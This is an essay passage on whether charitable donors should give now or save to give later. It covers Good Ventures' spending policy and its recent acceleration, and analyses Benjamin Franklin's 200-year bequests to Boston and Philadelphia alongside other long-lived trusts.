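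Karnofsky's last answer somewhat supported Christiano. Charities took GiveWell's work on new causes seriously because GiveWell had begun working closely with Good Ventures, which was giving away only a small part of a well-known fortune. Large savings and modest grants were evidently enough to get charities' attention, at least for a billionaire's foundation, but small donors had no such fund to join.

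By December, Karnofsky had moved further towards Wiblin's view, telling GiveWell's readers that he expected future opportunities to be better even after allowing for the disadvantages of waiting. He gave anyway, because skipping a year felt wrong and he wanted to stay in practice. Hassenfeld also gave, while admitting that this did not maximise the expected good. Their colleague Josh Rosenberg gave half his budget and publicly promised to give the rest by the end of the next year's giving season, so that he would not put it off indefinitely.

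### The advice to donors in 2015

80,000 Hours revised its guidance, *Should I help now or later?*, with Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2015. The article weighs the good opportunities lost by waiting against the knowledge and investment returns gained, including returns from investing in one's own skills. The revision also considers how stable a donor's views are about which causes matter most and how fast those causes are growing. It advises that donors who are likely to change their minds should usually wait, unless a gift would teach them or others something. It recommends giving early in a new and fast-growing field, because others may soon do the best work without the donor's help.

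80,000 Hours advises donors to first save enough to live on for six months, then start saving for retirement and pay off expensive debts, giving about 1% in the meantime to stay engaged. After that, it advises donors who are very unsure where to give to invest through a donor-advised fund. Donors who have chosen a cause should give soon if the cause is growing rapidly and little explored, and otherwise let their money compound.

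The rule is inconclusive for global poverty, which most of the debate was about. Total development aid is large and grows slowly, but the part spent on the most cost-effective programmes may be growing fast. 80,000 Hours was not confident which comparison was right.

### Good Ventures decides

Good Ventures had to decide every year whether to give tens of millions of dollars now or later. Under the policy in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), it would spend up to 5% of its available capital a year while its advisers were still learning. American law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5%, so this was low for a large foundation. It was also close to the expected real return, so the capital would stay roughly constant. Moskovitz and Tuna meant to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes, so the percentage would have to rise later.

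A grant within the budget had to do clearly more good than giving the same sum in cash to some of the world's poorest people, as the charity GiveDirectly does. Donors can give away billions this way at any time, so such gifts set a minimum for what saved money could achieve. Grants made mainly to learn about a new cause could fall short of this standard.

A year later the advisers had raised their estimate of what saved money could do. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning the money that Good Ventures would spend at the very end. His tentative guess was that it would do more than GiveWell's top charities did then. He illustrated this with four ways in which the advisers might find a use for billions that was five times as good:

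- they might give more weight to people in the far future;
- they might give more weight to animals;
- an outstanding cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might become able to absorb far more money;
- something might turn up that nobody had thought of.

He gave each a 10% chance and treated them as independent. The chance that at least one comes true is then

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, or about 34%

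A 34% chance of doing five times as much good is worth 1.7 times today's top charities, even if the last dollar otherwise achieves nothing. But the 34% assumes that the four possibilities are independent. If they were either all true or all false, the chance would be only 10%. The last dollar would then be worth about 0.7 times as much as a gift today, assuming it otherwise went to cash transfers, which do perhaps a fifth as much good as the top charities. In that case, giving now would be better. The real answer probably lies between these cases, since concern for the far future and concern about AI risk tend to go together.

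Karnofsky also thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which might require billions in safety spending. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate.

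His guess about the last dollar pointed towards giving the top charities as little as possible, but he recommended $50 million for them, about the same as the year before. Changing the grants by $100 million whenever his opinion changed would make it impossible for charities to plan, and he was uneasy about giving almost nothing to known ways of helping poor people in order to fund speculative projects. Grants for 2016 totalled over $100 million, up from under $20 million, but stayed below the 5% budget.

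### Spending faster in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes more than $200 million of this to other donors, which leaves about $800 million from Good Ventures. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the couple's fortune at $20 billion and mentions $10 billion placed in the foundation. Depending on whether these sums overlap, Good Ventures spent roughly 3 to 4% of its available wealth in 2025, still less than the 2015 ceiling.

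The pace then rose sharply. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. That would be at most 7 to 10% of the same wealth, and less if the wealth has grown. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", meaning a rate that will eventually use up the money. A fund earning a 5% real return can pay out 5% a year forever, but paying out 8% of the original sum each year exhausts it in about 20 years.

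GiveWell's recommended charities have received some of the largest increases. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for them for 2026, raised this to $1 billion in July, and in November promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Grants take longer than commitments. Reid reports that by the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations for the year.

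Coefficient Giving made the change mainly because it expects much more money to come. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that, according to the organisation's models, global health donors generally do most good when they spread their funding evenly over time, so that the most cost-effective opportunities receive money every year. If donors will have far more to spend in 2028, an extra dollar achieves more today than it will then. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums.

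This is Hassenfeld's argument, except that the cause is other donors' money. To spend more, Coefficient Giving has already raised the most it would pay in health grants to save a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100. If a dollar does half as much good, it takes 14 years of 5% returns to make up the loss.

The forecast could easily be wrong, because much of the expected money depends on volatile assets. One is Moskovitz's early stake in the AI company Anthropic, valued in the billions by a New York Times report quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says future funding is as likely to greatly exceed expectations as to be low or zero.

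Progress in AI is a secondary reason to give now. If the technology arrives safely and makes the world much richer, there may be less need for global health charity later. Coefficient Giving also cites Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster, so the new pace partly reflects the donors' preference.

Their experience with learning has been mixed. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her advisers had identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but were slow to act, partly because they waited for more research. Lead does irreversible harm to children's brains, and she regrets the lost years. Some early grants in little-explored fields, however, led to the kind of growth that Christiano and 80,000 Hours had thought possible. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student project that trained people for work on AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows, and the programme,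 now called MATS, trains around 100 at a time. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, chose this example in his Coefficient Giving letter to show that early bets compound, so it is weak evidence of how the average early grant turned out.

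## Benjamin Franklin's 200-year bequests to Boston and Philadelphia

Benjamin Franklin planned for 200 years, far longer than most people in the debate did. His bequests became the usual example of very patient giving because both funds lasted the full term.

Franklin may have taken the idea from a parody of the thrifty hero of his *Poor Richard's Almanack*. Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, a French essayist who admired Franklin, wrote the parody, *Testament de M. Fortuné Ricard* (1785). In it, a teacher of arithmetic leaves five sums of 100 livres to compound for 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 years and then pay for utopian projects. At 5%, the first would grow to about 13,000 livres and the last to nearly 4 trillion.

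Franklin certainly knew the satire. According to the database Radical Translations, the philosopher Richard Price printed a translation and wrote in his preface that Franklin had brought him the original. Hanson treats the bequests as Franklin's reply to the satire. Franklin gives a more personal reason in the codicil of 23 June 1789, printed with Franklin's Will. He says two friends lent him the money to set up as a printer, and he wants to help other young tradesmen in the same way. He had meant to leave £2,000 of his salary as President of Pennsylvania to make the Schuylkill River navigable, but decided the sum would achieve little there.

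### The plan and the forecast

Franklin left £1,000 to each city, to lend at 5% a year to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. Each could borrow between £15 and £60 and needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. The borrower repaid a tenth of the principal every year, with interest, and the managers lent the money out again.

After 100 years each city was to spend £100,000 on public works and go on lending the rest. After 200 years the city and its state would divide the whole fund, with about a quarter going to the city. Franklin worked out the sums as follows:

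£1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ £131,000

£131,000 − £100,000 = £31,000

£31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000

Franklin evidently rounded the growth factor to 131. The exact factor, 131.5, gives about £4,077,000. The forecast's more serious weakness is that it assumes no bad debts, no idle money and unpaid managers. Franklin admitted that it was perhaps "a vain fancy" to expect the plan to run without interruption.

At the exchange rate of the time, £1,000 was worth $4,444, so the final forecast of £4,061,000 for each city was about $18 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995), a doctoral dissertation on the two trusts, gives a matching combined total of $36 million. Appalachian State University's *Ben's Life and Will* converts the same £4,061,000 to only about $7 million, apparently because it uses a modern exchange rate.

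| | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gift | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| 1836–37 | about $39,800 | $24,326 | $23,627 at most |
| End of the first century | $582,000 | $431,756 | about $100,000 |
| End of the second century | $18 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |

The last two rows of balances come from *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* (Schwartz 2009). The final balances add up to the $6.5 million that Yenawine reports for 1991. Hanson used $5 million and $2.3 million, which may reflect a different valuation date. The discrepancy changes the annual return over 200 years by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

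Inflation makes the shortfall much worse than the table suggests. Prices rose about 15-fold between 1790 and 1990, so the $18 million Franklin forecast would have been worth about $270 million in 1990 dollars. Boston's fund reached less than 2% of that.

### Why the funds fell short

Philadelphia's managers were bad at collecting debts. By January 1837 they had lent to 193 people, mostly $260 each. Of the 112 who still owed money, 19 had never paid anything, and some of these accounts had been open for 34 years. The editor's note printed with Franklin's will quotes a city committee's warning that 58 of the bonds might be too old to enforce. The fund would be worth $23,627 if every borrower paid up, but the committee thought there was no hope of full repayment. It thought a better guide to the fund's value was the $16,192 that borrowers had repaid over the previous ten years.

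Boston pursued the guarantors instead. They repaid at least 50 of the 91 loans made after July 1811, in whole or in part, and the treasurer, William Minot, reported that he could not collect the balances on only four. PineStraw's *Follow the Money*, a review of Michael Meyer's history of the bequests, mentions just two Boston defaulters. But as more guarantors had to pay, fewer people were willing to sign, and by the 1830s the city was making no more than one loan a year. Minot put the unused money into the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, where it earned about 5⅓%. At the end of 1836 the company held $22,739 of the fund's $24,326.

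This investment probably explains most of the gap in growth between the two cities' funds. Boston's fund grew by more than 5% a year from 1836 to the end of the first century, compared with roughly 3% in Philadelphia. Schwartz writes that Philadelphia officials diverted large sums to cover the city's debts, though he also accuses Boston officials of raiding their fund for construction projects.

So Boston did better largely because it stopped doing what Franklin had asked. Yenawine criticises the managers in both cities for failing to keep lending to tradesmen, which was the purpose of the plan. But by then fewer young men could use the loans, because factories were replacing small workshops, apprenticeship was dying out, and a borrower still had to be married, under 25 and able to find two guarantors.

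The gap between the two funds narrowed in their second century. Boston's fund was about four times the size of Philadelphia's in 1890 and just over twice its size in 1990. If both cities withdrew the same share between those years, Philadelphia's remaining money grew faster than Boston's.

### Who received the money

Franklin's descendants went to court in both cities in 1890, arguing that English common law gave no basis for such trusts, but they lost. A Philadelphia judge held that a charity may last forever or for a fixed number of years.

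The lawsuit nevertheless delayed the division of Boston's fund, and the city then spent years disputing who controlled it. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, the aldermen and three ministers transferred $329,300 to the city treasurer in January 1894 to pay for a technical institute. In 1903 the state's highest court ruled that the aldermen had no authority over the fund, and the next year it appointed new managers. By January 1907 the fund had grown to $438,742. The managers spent almost all of it on the Franklin Union, a technical school that opened in 1908. According to History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class*, the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie had matched Franklin's money exactly with a gift of $408,396.48.

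Most of Philadelphia's public share went to the Franklin Institute, a centre for scientific and technical education that later opened a popular science museum. Franklin had recommended piping in clean water from Wissahickon Creek and improving the Schuylkill, but left the choice to the city. A technical school was arguably closer to his main purpose than the bridges and pavements he suggested. Schwartz reports that more than 85,000 students had attended the Boston school by 2009.

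In the bequest's second century, the managers widened the lending to cover academic and technical studies. Between 1962 and 1976 they lent $3,476,000 to 1,749 young people, an average of about $2,000 each. Most of the borrowers were living near subsistence. The loans revived Franklin's original idea in a form that young people could use.

The 1990 payout in Philadelphia began less well. After the split with Pennsylvania, the city had about $520,000, and officials proposed spending it on festivals featuring Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. The public objected, as the local news site Billy Penn recounts, and the mayor convened a panel of scholars. The city eventually funded scholarships for young people learning a trade. The Franklin Institute received $850,000, which it put toward a building campaign that included an IMAX cinema, according to its *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*. Since this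 is more than the city's share, at least part of it must have come from the state's. In Boston, the money ultimately went to the technical school that the first payout had built.

### Did the bequests outgrow the economy?

In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagined a hole in space that multiplies anything dropped into it a millionfold for strangers on the other side, and asked how tempted people would be to send gifts through. He argued that compound interest gives donors similar leverage over the distant future, and used Franklin's bequests as a real example. He calculated that, after inflation, they had grown 76-fold in Boston and 35-fold in Philadelphia, or 2.2% and 1.8% a year.

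His arithmetic is right, but it counts only the money left in 1990. Each fund had made a large payment after the first century. Franklin's plan left about 3/13 of the money invested, and Boston's payment of $329,300 fits this ratio if the fund then held about $428,000. If Boston had left everything invested and earned the same returns, the final balance would have been 13/3 times as large, or $19.5 million instead of $4.5 million. Applying the same correction to Philadelphia assumes that it also kept 3/13.

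| Real growth, 1790–1990 | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's calculation, final balance only | 76 times (2.2% a year) | 35 times (1.8% a year) |
| Same method, with balances of $4.5 million and $2 million | 68 times (2.1% a year) | 30 times (1.7% a year) |
| Corrected for the first payout | about 300 times (2.9% a year) | about 130 times (2.5% a year) |

Hanson therefore understated the returns by about 0.7 percentage points a year. The corrected returns are still well below the growth rate of the American economy. By standard historical estimates, the economy was about 2,000 times larger in 1990 than in 1790, so it grew by nearly 4% a year. At that rate, £1,000 would have become about $130 million in 1990 dollars. Much of the growth came from the population, which rose more than 60-fold. Output per person grew by less than 2% a year, so both funds grew faster than the average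 American's income.

Almost all of Boston's shortfall arose in the fund's second century. Prices in the early 1890s were close to those of 1790, so the first-century return of about 4.5% a year was nearly all real, and it roughly matched economic growth. From 1894 to 1990, the part that stayed invested earned about 4% a year before inflation but little more than 1% after it.

In Christiano's terms, the return on Franklin's funds (r) was lower than the growth rate of the economy (g). This is weak evidence against Hanson's claim that investors can outgrow the economy, because Franklin capped the return at 5% and his managers could never choose investments freely. Low-interest loans to tradesmen were also part of the gift. If a borrower would otherwise have paid 8%, he saved three percentage points of interest, and the fund's balance did not include that benefit.

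Franklin's bequests are evidence that a charitable fund can survive for 200 years. Both funds lasted through a civil war, two world wars, several financial crises and a challenge from Franklin's own family. But they are famous because they lasted, so their survival does not show how likely a new fund is to do the same.

### Other long trusts, and the law

Hanson ended his parable by asking why nobody copied Franklin. Eighteen months later, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen pointed him to several people who had, mostly without success. Hanson quoted their stories at length in the Overcoming Bias post *Let Us Give To Future*.

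Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of a fortune of about £600,000 to compound until every heir then living was dead. His distant descendants would then receive more than £19 million. Critics feared that two or three immensely rich men would buy seats in the House of Commons. Litigation over the will lasted until 1859, involved more than a hundred lawyers, and consumed much of the fortune. Parliament changed the law so that nobody could repeat the scheme.

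Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was far more ambitious. From 1936 he put $2.8 million into trusts lasting 500 and 1,000 years, for beneficiaries that included the Unitarian Church, Hartwick College and the state of Pennsylvania. At 5% a year, $2.8 million would grow to about $110 quadrillion in 500 years, roughly a thousand times the world's current annual output. In 1977 an economist told a Pennsylvania court that the trusts would eventually "absolutely own the world". The trusts survived, but they had to pay out their income every year instead of accumulating it.

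A more modest fund did work. The suffragist Anna C. Mott put $1,000 in a 100-year account, which paid $215,000 to the city of Toledo in 2002. It returned 5.5% a year, or about 2.4% after inflation, close to the corrected figures for Franklin's funds.

Hanson concluded that many people are willing to give to the distant future but that the law stops them, largely because others fear that such funds will come to dominate the economy. He thought this fear was misplaced because large funds would raise saving and lower interest rates, which would encourage everyone to plan further ahead. He added that the donors would be dead and could influence the world only through their written instructions, which would be mostly charitable.

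The law stopped Holdeen's trusts from compounding and stopped anyone in Britain from imitating Thellusson, but it was much more lenient toward Franklin and Mott. Nearly every American state had laws against perpetual trusts, but the courts gave charities more leeway. In 1919 Indiana passed a law specifically to allow a 500-year charitable trust set up by Charles Fairbanks, a former US vice president, though that fund was not meant to grow. Christiano noted in *Giving now vs later* that donor-advised funds are exempt from the 5% payout rule for American foundations. A donor who wants to wait a century therefore has legal ways to try, but Hanson's few examples are weak evidence that many people want to.

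### Does the record of failure settle the matter?

Branwen drew a much bleaker lesson from history. In reply to *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, he estimated that 99% of organisations die within a century. He also argued that there must have been tens of thousands of waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments that their founders meant to last forever, and that very few survive. He knew of no endowed temple or hospital from the Greco-Roman world that is still running.

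He thought that growth adds to the danger, because a rich institution attracts people who want to take its wealth. The Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown seized its property. Founders also struggle to write good rules, because loose rules let later managers use the fund for their own purposes, while strict ones can tie it to a purpose that no longer matters. Franklin's bequests had both problems, since officials diverted money and the loan rules remained in force after the apprenticeship system had ended.

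Trammell later replied that the failures were not independent. A single conquest can destroy thousands of endowments at once, so counting each one separately exaggerates the risk. If such a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, an endowment has only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the same disaster strikes every endowment, losing a thousand may be as likely as losing one. Trammell also questioned whether all the founders had meant their institutions to be permanent, and whether risk rises with size. He thought recent attempts such as Franklin's and Holdeen's were too few to support a conclusion.

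Branwen disagreed, arguing that most founders clearly intended permanence and that Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf. He is probably right about the founders, but Trammell's statistical point still holds, and it matters a great deal for shorter waits. A fund with a 0.5% yearly risk of failure has a 78% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 10% if 99% of funds fail within a century.

Christiano had conceded in his March 2013 post that history offers almost no successful funds of this kind. He gave three reasons for not treating this as strong evidence:

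1. He knew of few serious attempts to build up wealth while guarding against collapse and value drift. People today may simply be trying plans that their ancestors never thought of.
2. Better communication makes it easier to find a successor who shares the donor's values, even if only one person in a million does.
3. There is a reasonable chance that present legal and political systems will last longer than any before them, and a fund can now move its money abroad if one country collapses.

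Most waqfs existed to spend their income on a mosque, a school or a hospital, so Branwen's thousands of examples contradict the first reason less than they seem to. They are evidence of whether an institution can survive, but little evidence of whether it could also have compounded its wealth. Franklin's managers tried to keep the funds going and make them grow, and their experience partly supports the second reason. Boston's fund suffered because its managers inherited the job through their office and had no particular commitment to his aims. Christiano proposed that each donor choose a like-minded successor, who would in time choose another.

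The third reason covers war and confiscation but not ordinary mismanagement. Branwen's most awkward example is the estate of the American businessman Wellington R. Burt. Its value fell from about $400 million to $100 million after inflation over almost a century, despite being in one of the most stable and fastest-growing economies in history, with no confiscation and only minor payments and legal defeats.
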